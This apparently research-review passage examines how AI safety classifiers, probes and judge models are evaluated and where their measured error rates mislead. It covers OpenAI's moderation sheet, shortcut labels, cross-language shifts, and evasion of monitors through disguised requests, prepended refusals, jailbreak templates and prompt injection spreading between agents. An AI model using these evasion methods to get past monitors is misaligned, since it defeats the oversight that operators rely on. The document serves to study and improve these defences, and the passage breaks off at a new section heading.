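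François and colleagues describe two kinds of classifier for previously unseen abuse images. One kind learns from confirmed abuse material. The other combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids training on images that are illegal to possess in most cases, but it can miss an image if the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. An engineer choosing a tool for a platform usually can't find out which kind a vendor sells. The researchers report that teams then set thresholds wrongly, send the wrong material to human reviewers, or give up on the tool.

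They blame the market for some of this. Fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for unseen abuse material, so a vendor loses little by staying silent. Elsewhere in AI, developers can choose from hundreds of models, and a clear account of a model's limits can help win customers. OpenAI published a card for its own child-abuse image classifier seven months after their article.

### OpenAI's information sheet, part by part

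The sheet that OpenAI published for its omni-moderation classifier on 2 June 2026 is a good test of what disclosure provides in practice. Developers had been using the classifier since September 2024. The sheet's main results cover only text and are given as areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The table below lists them beside the results that Markov and colleagues reported for an earlier OpenAI model on public data.

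| Category | 2024 model (OpenAI's sheet) | Earlier model (Markov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| Violence | 0.875 | 0.737 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.872 | 0.764 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | 0.619 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.826 | – |
| Violence, graphic | 0.822 | 0.606 |
| Hate | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | – |
| Illicit, violent | 0.725 | – |
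| Hate, threatening | 0.711 | 0.727 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.673 | – |
| Harassment, threatening | 0.637 | – |

The newer model appears much better on harassment and slightly worse on sexual content and hate. But readers can't tell whether the model or the test changed, because the sheet doesn't identify which messages each figure is based on. The sheet supplies one of the seven parts of a declaration, partly supplies three, and omits three.

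The sheet does supply the **construct**, and its definitions are often precise. Abuse aimed at chess players, for example, counts as harassment rather than hate because chess players aren't a protected group. But the definitions don't fully match the public test set the sheet links to. OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022) lists labels for only eight of the thirteen categories. It also defines violence as content that promotes or glorifies violence, whereas the sheet's newer definition covers anything that depicts it. A sober news report about a bombing would therefore count as violence under the sheet's definition but not under the test set's.

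On **alternative explanations**, the sheet reports that OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples to stop the model from treating words for social groups as signs of hate. The area for hateful content then rose from 0.417 to 0.551. This result, from an earlier version of the model, shows that overall accuracy improved, but not how far words for social groups still raise the scores of harmless messages.

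OpenAI gives little information about the **applicable population**. It notes that the evaluations date from 26 September 2024 and don't cover more recent datasets or models. They were already twenty months old when published. OpenAI's current guide shows developers how to moderate replies from GPT-6.2 Astra, a 2026 model whose writing couldn't have been in the test. The classifier also accepts images in six categories, but the sheet has no image results, so no published figure supports the violence score for the war-film frame in OpenAI's documentation.

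The sheet's mention of better accuracy in forty languages comes from the launch announcement. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports an improvement in 98% of the languages tested, including a 6.4-fold gain in Telugu. A gain that large suggests the old model was very poor in Telugu, and without the starting figure nobody can tell whether the new one is good.

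The sheet omits **error limits and confidence**. The launch announcement describes the scores as calibrated, and OpenAI told developers in a forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that their thresholds should work very similarly with later models. The current guide is more cautious and warns about recalibration. A comparison of scores with observed frequencies would have settled this and naturally belongs in the sheet, but the sheet doesn't include one.

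OpenAI also omits **subgroup error rates**, although it acknowledges that the model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes. It describes the **context of use** only as a general purpose and sets no **non-use boundary**. The guide suggests "intervening with accounts that submit flagged content" as one use of the results. Perspective API's sample card, by contrast, ruled out judgements about individuals in a single line.

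The description of the training data, which OpenAI seems to have reused, should also disappoint supporters of disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on openness, gave the company zero for data acquisition when it offered almost the same sentence about two other models. The sentence lists publicly available internet data as a source. The public test set has been online since 2022, so it could have been included, and OpenAI doesn't state in the sheet whether it kept the test set out of the training data. This also matters for the accuracy view, because the first condition for generalisation is that the training data be independent of the test data.

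### Why an area does not give an error rate

Most of the sheet's evidence consists of those thirteen areas. A developer can calculate such an area on a test set by placing the threshold at the score of each harmful message in turn, working out the precision there, and averaging the results. According to *Resolving power* (2023), the measured curve can be imprecise, especially when the test set is small or few of its cases are harmful.

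Suppose two classifiers score the same 100 test messages, three of which are harmful. Classifier A ranks the harmful messages first, second and thirtieth by score. Its precision at those three ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/30, which averages 0.70. Classifier B ranks them first, fourth and fifth, for precisions of 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, which also average 0.70.

A developer who needs to catch all three harmful messages would have to flag 27 harmless ones with A but only two with B. If the developer can review only two messages, A is better, because both of its flags would be correct and one of B's would be wrong. Each classifier's area is the same in both situations.

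It also depends on how many harmful messages the test set contains. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, use this formula for the precision at a threshold t:

precision(t) = 1 − (share of all messages that are harmless) × (false positive rate at t) ÷ (share of all messages flagged at t)

For the earlier example of 1,000 messages, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.125, or 64% as before. If only 0.55% of messages are harmful, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of about 8%. The area averages precisions like these, so a classifier can score well on a test set with many harmful messages and still produce mostly false alarms in a live service.

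Measured performance can change a lot from one test set to another. The earlier OpenAI model scored 0.905 for hate on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 0.647 on a collection of tweets. Differences in base rate, language and what annotators counted as hate could all have contributed. A developer who knew only one of these scores would have badly misjudged the other.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking raises the area more than correcting one near the bottom. The area is therefore a reasonable measure for a company that will act on only a few high-scoring messages, but a worse one for a first-stage filter meant to catch nearly every message about suicide. For that filter, the serious mistakes are harmful messages with low scores.

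### Whether a fuller document would have appeared

The best defense of OpenAI is that, realistically, it would otherwise have published no sheet at all. The company gives the classifier away and had run it for twenty months without one. If critics treat every gap as a scandal, other developers may decide that publishing nothing is safer. François and colleagues describe this problem in child safety, where nobody wants to be the first to publish imperfect results when there are no competitors' figures to compare them with. They advise developers to start by publishing whatever evaluations they have, along with the known weaknesses.

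The reply is convincing where documentation is expensive to produce or hard to share. Measuring errors separately for many groups and languages takes thousands of new labels. Markov and colleagues withheld OpenAI's test set of real user messages for privacy and legal reasons. Shared infrastructure could ease some of these problems. François and colleagues propose secure servers, run by trusted child-protection organisations, on which developers could test a classifier against verified abuse images without holding the images themselves.

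OpenAI could have filled other gaps with little work. Its service returns a flag as well as a score, so the company has already chosen its thresholds. It describes the scores as calibrated, so it presumably has the data to show how well calibrated they are. It could calculate margins of error from test results it already holds, and it needs no data to list unsuitable uses.

Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out the thresholds, because a developer can estimate them by sending many messages and noting the score at which the flag appears. François and colleagues address the wider worry that disclosure helps abusers by pointing to computer security, where experts advise against relying on secrecy since attackers find weaknesses anyway.

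Disclosure also works only if deployers can fill the remaining gaps themselves. A large platform can label its own traffic and use the results to choose a threshold. A small forum with OpenAI's 2022 rate of self-harm content would find about nine such messages in a random sample of 10,000. That is far too few to measure recall reliably, so the forum's owner depends on the developer for the figures missing from the sheet.

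## Whether good prediction makes alternative explanations irrelevant

A forum owner's filter for threats could agree with good reference labels on new messages because its score responds to something other than the threats. On the accuracy view, the owner needn't ask what the score responds to, but an owner who doesn't ask may find out only when the filter stops working.

Suppose a test set has 100 threats and 900 harmless messages, and 90 of the threats and nine of the harmless messages are in capital letters. A classifier that only detects capitals would have a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 1% and a precision of 91%. Machine learning researchers call a feature like this a shortcut. If the owner then moves the classifier to a football forum, where fans type 20% of their harmless messages in capitals and only 30% of threats are in capitals, recall drops to 30% and the false positive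 rate rises to 20%. The owner could not have predicted this change from the original error rates, even though they were correct for the test set.

Supporters of the accuracy view can fairly reply that the owner used the wrong test set. A sample of football messages would have exposed the failure without any theory of what a threat is. But someone has to label that sample, and has to know that a change to football messages calls for a new test. An owner who knew that the classifier responded to capitals would have expected errors on those messages immediately. A classifier can also use dialect or second-language writing as a shortcut, and its errors then fall on the people who write that way.

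The reply also assumes the labels are sound. If the labels reflect the same shortcut the classifier uses, even a perfectly representative test will not reveal the problem.

### Eleven checks on a probe

In a Fujitsu study that appeared in November 2026, Li and colleagues tried to separate good prediction from the reasons for it. They tested probes on four families of open language models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) in five settings. In one, they presented requests either as test questions or as casual conversation. In the others, they changed the model's persona, added jailbreak templates (text meant to get round a model's safeguards), mixed English with another language, or had the user press the model to agree. Including repeated runs and two models without instruction training, they tested 60 combinations.

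Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an unsafe reply, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, random guessing gives about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards. The researchers subtract a comparison method's AUROC from the probe's to see whether the probe adds anything.

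They then set eleven checks, most with a pass mark fixed before the final runs. The first eight in the table concern prediction. The ninth has no pass mark, and the last two apply only to claims about what causes the model's behaviour.

| Check | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples differ in the construct, not through placeholder text or lopsided categories | Partial: 4 of 22 data tests failed |
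| Layer | The probe uses a middle or late stage of the model's computation, and results for nearby stages are reported | Pass |
| Shortcut | AUROC falls by less than 0.15 when requests are paraphrased | Pass: it fell by 0.007 |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training | Pass |
| Length | Matching examples for length changes AUROC by no more than 0.05, or a statistical correction removes the effect of length | Partial |
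| Natural data | AUROC is at least 0.70 on data from outside the study | Partial: 4 of 8 datasets tested, all passed |
| Input only | The probe beats a method that uses only the words' initial numerical codes by at least 0.10 | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | AUROC falls to about 0.5 after training on randomly shuffled labels | Pass |
| Manipulation | Losses under deliberate interference are reported | Large losses |
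| Causal agreement | Three methods agree on how strongly the probe's signal affects the model | Fail in all four families |
| Specificity | Removing the signal leaves the model's other abilities intact | Partial: Llama passed, Qwen failed, two untested |

Passing a shortcut check is weak evidence if the check leaves a shortcut in place. In the setting with test questions, the requests carried item numbers that happened to correlate with the labels. Paraphrasing a request did not remove its number, so the probe could pass the check while still using the numbers. Some analyses also included the same requests in both the training and test data, so a probe could have done well by recognising requests from training. Earlier, a software fault had supplied placeholder text instead of real examples, so a probe could get a perfect AUROC by detecting the placeholders.

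### Reply length and the choice of comparator

The clearest alternative explanation was reply length, which separated the Llama cases almost perfectly in the persona setting, with an AUROC of 0.995 against 0.728 for the probe. Length also had a higher AUROC than the probe on Qwen (0.655 to 0.583) and Gemma (0.710 to 0.548), but a slightly lower one on Mistral (0.640 to 0.665).

These figures show that the test was a poor way to tell whether the Llama probe detected anything more interesting than length, because a word count would have done better. They don't prove that the probe measured length, since a probe that measured only length should also have scored close to 0.995. Someone who saw only the probe's average lead of 0.204 over the original comparison method in this setting would have had a much better impression.

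The comparator mattered as much in the setting with test questions. The probes beat a simple detector, which searched replies for sixteen patterns of refusal, by an average of 0.385. But that detector scored between 0.312 and 0.487 on the instruction-trained models, which is worse than guessing. When Li and colleagues compared the probes with a pool of three judge models, the probes led by 0.08 at recognising harmful requests and trailed by 0.01 at predicting unsafe replies. Against the best single judge for each task, the probes led by 0.018 and trailed by 0.010.

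Part of that change came from the probes, because the first comparison averaged several types of probe while the later ones used whichever type had scored best on the test data. That choice favoured the probes, but they still had no lead on unsafe replies. The researchers had once produced an even larger apparent advantage by reading one judge's scores backwards, which made the Qwen probe look 0.818 better at recognising harmful requests. After the correction, it was 0.030 better.

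A developer who reports that a classifier "outperforms existing methods" should have to name those methods and give their scores. Otherwise, the claim may only mean that those methods were very bad.

### What the probes could still predict

The same study contains the best evidence for the accuracy view. After submitting the paper, Li and colleagues trained new probes to predict unsafe replies directly. They gave every test question the same item number and sorted the 1,000 requests into 700 groups of identical content. They kept all copies of a request together, in either the training data or the test data.

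On Llama, the new probe predicted unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.983 (95% interval 0.967 to 0.995). It made each prediction before the model began its reply, so it couldn't have used the reply's length directly. The AUROC was lower for the other families, at 0.889 for Qwen, 0.899 for Mistral and 0.938 for Gemma. On harmful requests alone, the Llama probe still reached 0.973, so its predictions didn't depend only on whether a request was harmful. The score of 0.069 for the domestic violence request, which Llama refused, came from a probe of this kind.

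Probes for harmful requests also reached AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 on 800 requests from a separate dataset. A method that used only word frequencies reached 0.607, so vocabulary alone, at least as that method captured it, doesn't explain the probes' performance.

Good prediction may be enough for an operator who wants to decide which replies need a closer look. In one simulation, the researchers sent only 35% of cases from a probe to the judge models and kept 99% of the judges' AUROC. They chose the 35% figure on the same data they used to measure the result, and they didn't measure how many unsafe replies this setup would miss. But the simulation shows how a probe could be useful without anyone knowing exactly what it detects.

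The new result is persuasive largely because the researchers had removed the item numbers and the repeated requests. A higher AUROC from the old data would have been less persuasive. Good prediction can count against an alternative explanation if that explanation predicts a different result on the same test.

Good prediction still leaves some alternative explanations open. Most safe replies to harmful requests are probably refusals, so the new probe may predict refusal more than danger. Replies were also labeled unsafe when at least three of four judge models rated them unsafe, so if the judges share a mistake, a probe can learn it and still be scored as correct.

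### Labels that reward the shortcut

Li and colleagues came across an extreme case of this while building their tests. They used one judge model both to create the labels and as the comparison method, so its AUROC was automatically 1.00. Testing specialists call it "criterion contamination" when the standard for judging a test depends on something that also feeds into the test. Contamination is usually harder to spot than it was here.

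*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examines DonkeyRail, a classifier designed to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. An agent might retrieve an email with a hidden instruction and copy the instruction into a reply, which another agent then obeys. DonkeyRail scores how closely a reply's wording matches the emails the agent retrieved. Its AUROC was 0.998 on 2,995 stored examples, but those examples were labeled positive exactly when they contained a particular role-play phrase. Copying that phrase into a reply therefore made the example positive and also raised its score.

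Xiao replaced the phrase with a measure of behaviour. The planted instruction was to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Each later agent received a new ticket, so it couldn't succeed by copying an old answer. The instruction counted as having spread only if the next two agents both produced the correct number for their own tickets.

With gpt-6-luna, 19 of 72 attempts spread, and DonkeyRail caught 11 of the 19. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 in which the agent had correctly quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request. It flagged none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements. One would expect this pattern from a detector of copied text.

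The drop in performance may not be due entirely to the phrase-based labels, because the old and new tests also used different messages. None of the new replies contained the phrase, and nobody had recorded whether the old examples changed another agent's behaviour. As Xiao acknowledges, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

A high AUROC against a stand-in label does not by itself guarantee that scores predict the real behaviour, as a mathematical argument in the paper shows. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the stand-in label is positive whenever the score is above 0.5. The AUROC against that label is exactly 1. Suppose also that the label agrees with the real behaviour in a share *a* of cases, regardless of the score within each half, so that a truly harmful case scores in the upper half with probability *a* and a truly harmless one scores in the lower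 half with probability *a*.

Pick one harmful and one harmless case at random. With probability *a*², both are in the right half and the harmful one scores higher. With probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), both fall in the same half, and either is equally likely to score higher. The AUROC against real behaviour is therefore

*a*² + ½ × 2*a*(1 − *a*) = *a*.

If the label agrees with the behaviour in 80% of cases, a classifier that predicts the label perfectly has a true AUROC of 0.80 for the behaviour. At 50% agreement, it does no better than chance. These figures assume that labelling errors are evenly spread. Real errors won't be, so developers can't use the same formula to correct their own figures. They need to compare the label with the behaviour on a sample of the same messages.

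### Judges that react to a refusal

Phrase rules are crude, and most developers now use language models to produce labels. These judges can also rely on shortcuts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 596 chatbot replies. One judge was a dedicated classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The other three were small general-purpose models instructed to decide whether each reply provided the harmful content requested.

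The last column below, derived from Gao's precision and recall figures, shows the share of the same replies that each judge would label as harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

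A developer who used the last judge could report that a model produced harmful content in only 3% of cases, when people would have counted 45%. Statistical methods can correct for judge error, but they require human labels for at least some of the replies.

Gao then took harmful replies that each judge had correctly identified and added a sentence of refusal at the start, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The three general-purpose judges reversed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, but the HarmBench classifier did so in only 0.4%. Two annotators checked a sample of 80 replies that had fooled a judge through this or similar harmless additions. They disagreed on five, but after settling those disagreements they classed all 80 as harmful. In two of the five, the refusal had also misled one of the annotators. Gao concludes that a judge of this kind measures politeness rather than harm.

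That slightly overstates the evidence. All three judges were small models, Gao tried only one set of instructions, and one result is based on 16 replies and another on 47. A leading model from late 2026 might do much better. Still, the experiment shows that asking a judge about a reply's content doesn't ensure that its verdict depends on that content.

If the judge marks every reply that opens with an apology as safe, a classifier trained on its labels can learn to do the same. A test that uses labels from the same judge would then show misleadingly high accuracy, and adding more test messages would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

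Deliberate manipulation makes these problems worse. Gao found, as did Li and colleagues, that someone with access to a classifier's internal workings could defeat it far more often than ordinary changes in wording did. A classifier's accuracy on messages from people who aren't trying to evade it is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on messages from people who are.

### Labels from a stronger classifier

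*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that depends on a much more capable judge. After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

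These are the right figures if Anthropic wants to replace the stronger classifier with one that uses less computation. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the extra computation at under 2%, while some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. A company can accept somewhat less agreement with the stronger classifier to save that much computation.

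The 78% is the share of conversations flagged by the stronger classifier that self-assessment also flags, not the share of all harmful conversations. If the stronger classifier flags 80 of 100 harmful conversations and no harmless ones, self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80. Nobody has measured what it does with the other 20, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Any of those 20 that it flagged would count as false positives, even though the conversations are harmful. The published false positive rate could therefore be too high. It could also be too low if the stronger classifier wrongly flags harmless conversations and self-assessment flags them too.

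According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude's self-assessment on examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the stronger model misclassified medical questions as drug requests, Claude could learn the same error, and comparing it with a similar classifier wouldn't expose the problem.

Other evidence is more independent. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing type of harm barely fell. For fraud, it ranged from 80% to more than 90%. Claude therefore wasn't just matching the wording of fraud examples from this training, though the result still depends on who labelled the test conversations. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. It once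 found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

A discovery like that is good evidence that the score responds to real misuse. It doesn't show the classifier's recall, because nobody knows how many similar customers went unnoticed. It doesn't show the false positive rate either, because a report of successes leaves out the investigations that found nothing.

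### Tests for alternative explanations

A critic can always think of another explanation, and no developer can test them all, so a declaration should concentrate on features that plausibly correlate with harm in the test data but might not in actual use. Five tests cover most of the problems described above, and several take very little effort.

The easiest check is to compare the classifier with simple baselines. The developer measures how well message length, word frequencies, refusal phrases and similar features predict the labels on their own, and reports those results next to the classifier's. A strong baseline doesn't prove that the classifier uses the feature, as the Llama length result shows. If a baseline is strong, the developer should match harmful and harmless cases on that feature and test the classifier again, or check whether adding the classifier's score improves on the baseline.

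Matched pairs, such as the benign and malicious versions of each task in *OpenSafeIntent*, can rule out more alternative explanations because the developer controls what changes. The declaration can report how often the harmful version scores higher. It should also report how far scores move when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as a polite opening or an item number.

Using synthetic test messages doesn't automatically control for other differences between harmful and harmless exchanges. Anthropic reports that its classifier for nuclear weapons queries detected 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on synthetic exchanges, with no false positives. The correct labels were known in advance, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges. But the harmful exchanges may have been blunter or more technical than the harmless ones, and matched pairs would help rule that out as the explanation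 for the result.

Sometimes a matched pair shows that the classifier can't make the distinction. Xiao built 64 pairs in which the task, the retrieved text and the reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A method given only the text got 64 of the 128 decisions right, the same as guessing. A better classifier using the same text wouldn't have helped, because the missing information was in the policy.

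Developers should also split their data by content, so that all copies, translations and paraphrases of a request are in either the training set or the test set, not both. A declaration should state how many distinct requests the test set contains as well as how many messages, since 1,000 messages may contain only 700 distinct requests. Exact matching will miss close paraphrases, so developers need to explain how they searched for them.

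Testing agreement with an independent measure takes the most resources, but it matters most when a score can lead to a suspension. The measure must not share the classifier's inputs, training labels or likely mistakes. Xiao's ticket numbers are a good example. Xiao also cites depression research by Tong Li and colleagues, in which language models appeared to do better when they analysed the same diagnostic interview that had produced the depression score, but the advantage didn't extend to a separate self-report measure. For harmful replies, trained people could label a sample without seeing the classifier's scores. The sample must include low-scoring cases and enough harmful ones to be informative. Li and colleagues planned a human check of 200 replies from the setting in which users press the model to agree, but the judge models had marked only two of those as unsafe. They also withdrew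 earlier figures for human agreement because they couldn't recover the completed labels.

The remaining test is whether the score measures the intended property or a related one. A classifier for unsafe replies should still separate safe from unsafe ones when every request is harmful, and when every reply begins with a refusal. A classifier for malicious intent should still separate malicious from benign messages when they are all about the same dangerous topic. Researchers who study AI models' knowledge of themselves have a similar problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found that the positive studies it reviewed couldn't distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. A model that correctly states who made it may only be repeating a sentence from its training data, and asking it more questions of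 the same kind wouldn't show whether it is.

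## Whether error rates hold outside the population that was tested

A classifier that passes every check for shortcuts can still do badly on messages unlike the ones its developer tested. Its applicable population is the set of cases to which the developer claims the measured error rates apply. "English-speaking users" is too vague, because the developer also has to state what type of content the classifier scores, which model wrote the replies, what period the messages come from, and whether the people who wrote them were trying to avoid detection.

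Content type alone can greatly change a classifier's error rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. One probe, trained only on shorter prompts, missed about 10% of short attack prompts but 88% of attacks inside very long prompts full of computer code. A developer who tested only short prompts could truthfully report a recall of about 90% to a service whose users paste in whole code libraries. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that confidence can also become unreliable: for every public safety classifier tested, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average in at least one unfamiliar format.

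### Changes in mix, meaning and behaviour

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of explicit threats but only 40% of veiled ones. Its overall recall is an average, weighted by how common each kind of threat is:

recall = Σ wₖrₖ

Here wₖ is the share of harmful messages that belong to kind k, and rₖ is the recall for that kind. If 80% of the threats in the test are explicit, overall recall is 84%. On a service where only 30% are explicit, overall recall drops to 56.5%, even though recall for each kind is unchanged.

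An operator who knows the new mix of threats can calculate the new overall recall without another test if the developer has published recall for each kind of threat. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to statistical methods that reweight test cases this way when the change is known. But reweighting can't help with a kind of threat that the test didn't include.

A change in meaning is harder to correct. "I'm going to destroy you tonight" is banter between two people about to play an online game, but it may be a threat when it comes from a former partner. The same words need different labels in the two settings, so reweighting the old labeled examples still gives the wrong answer. Local rules can also change which label is correct. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents safety tests in 13 language settings, built from 17 regulatory sources, and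 the label on each test case depends on the local rule. One of the paper's classifiers accepts a written rule along with the message, so an operator can specify what counts as a violation, but someone still has to measure how often the classifier errs under the new rule.

People can also change what they write because they know a classifier will score it. That lowers recall for the kinds of message the developer tested and produces new kinds that didn't exist during testing.

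### Separating a weak language from harder content

A safety measure may do worse on translated prompts because the language is difficult for every model, because one model is weak in it, or because particular prompts became harder in translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes. It measured how safely chatbots respond to harmful prompts, not how well a separate classifier scores them, but a developer comparing a classifier across languages has the same problem.

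They put 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, which gave 1.9 million responses. To analyse them they used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are:

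- θⱼ, the model's general safety, and δⱼL, how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than in English
- βᵢ, how hard the prompt is in English
- γL, the extra difficulty that language L adds to every prompt for every model
- τᵢL, the extra difficulty of this one prompt in language L
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

A model with θ = 2 responds safely 88% of the time to a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0 in English, where the language terms are zero. In a language with γ = 0.5, the rate falls to 82%. If the prompt also has τ = 1 in that language, the rate falls to 62%.

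The responses alone can't separate γ, the effect of the language, from τ, the additional effect for each prompt, because raising γ by one and lowering every τ by one gives the same probabilities. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that behaved about the same way across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also pushed the other τ values towards zero unless the data strongly supported a gap. A drop on the anchors is then attributed to the language, and any further drop on another prompt is attributed to that prompt. This method assumes that the anchors are stable across languages, which the researchers describe as an approximation.

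Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English, so the results don't support a simple rule that less common languages are less safe. Grok, xAI's model family, gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Those 22 configurations aren't independent, because many are the same model with different sampling settings, but 22 of 53 configurations showed the same pattern on a second dataset.

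Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few bad translations had large effects. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", which is no longer a harmful request. When the researchers fitted their model without one language, it could still rank responses in that language by how likely they were to be safe, with an AUROC of 0.875. A developer could use such a ranking to guess which prompts will cause trouble in an untested language, but not to determine the error rate there.

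In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards, which are classifiers that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. For each of 1,220 labelled actions, they translated only the user's request and left the action, the earlier steps and the label unchanged. Any change in a guard's verdict beyond its ordinary randomness therefore came from the language.

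No fixed adjustment to the English figures could have accounted for all the changes in other languages, because errors moved in different directions. In Amharic, the recall of one small guard, Nemotron Nano 9B, fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more of the harmless actions. With a single Turkish instruction, another guard went from blocking 12% of the steps in the task to blocking 92%.

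Results for the three leading general models in the test changed by about a point at most, although the researchers didn't run two of them in Swahili or Amharic. The third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts even when it didn't receive the user's request, which helps explain why translating the request made no difference. Training can also narrow the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that guards trained separately in ten South Asian languages classified user requests with 84% to 85% accuracy, compared with 86% for the English guard.

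### Recall depends on how hard people try

If a classifier catches 95% of disguised requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts aren't independent, and people learn from the ones that fail, so the true figure could be higher. But failed attempts also get flagged, so a company that reviews the whole account may catch someone whose last message got through.

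A classifier's miss rate can depend heavily on how the test requests are disguised. In Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, the probe selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of plain attack requests, 2.4% of requests altered with older, published tricks, and 42.5% when another model disguised each request afresh. The threshold was the same in all three tests. A company that tested no disguises except the published tricks would have wrongly concluded that disguise made requests easier to catch.

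The 58% recall depends on both the probe and the effort put into evading it. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, with a check that the result still drew a harmful response. An earlier, more elaborate method that used repeated feedback was not significantly better at evading the probe, but someone with a newer model or more knowledge of the probe might do much better. Reporting "58% recall against evasion" is therefore incomplete without the date, the tools, the number of attempts, and what the testers could see.

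### Judges that score altered outputs

Safety researchers also select for their own classifiers' errors, often without intending to. They alter a prompt until the model's reply is labeled harmful, usually by a judge model. If they try enough variations, the judge will mislabel some harmless replies, which then count as successes. With a false positive rate of 1%, a hundred independent harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

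*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges against human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, used several attack methods on four open models, and collected 6,642 human labels on the replies. They compared the judges with the labels on a subset that had equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench judge classified 45% of one model's replies correctly and 58% of another's. JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's replies, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold could not have fixed it.

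Earlier evidence was much better: the precision and recall that Gao reported for a HarmBench classifier imply that it agreed with the human majority on about 90% of replies. The two tests used different attacks, monitored models and labelling rules, and they also selected replies differently. In the later study, annotators labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most ordinary refusals. Because those are easy to classify, the judges' near-chance accuracy applies only to the doubtful cases, and they would probably do much better on all replies.

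Those doubtful cases can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. That attack can generate up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Adding more judges isn't a reliable remedy, because the four judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shared weakness in Chinese, where two ways of rearranging text lowered recall for all seven judges tested.

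### The Epic sepsis model

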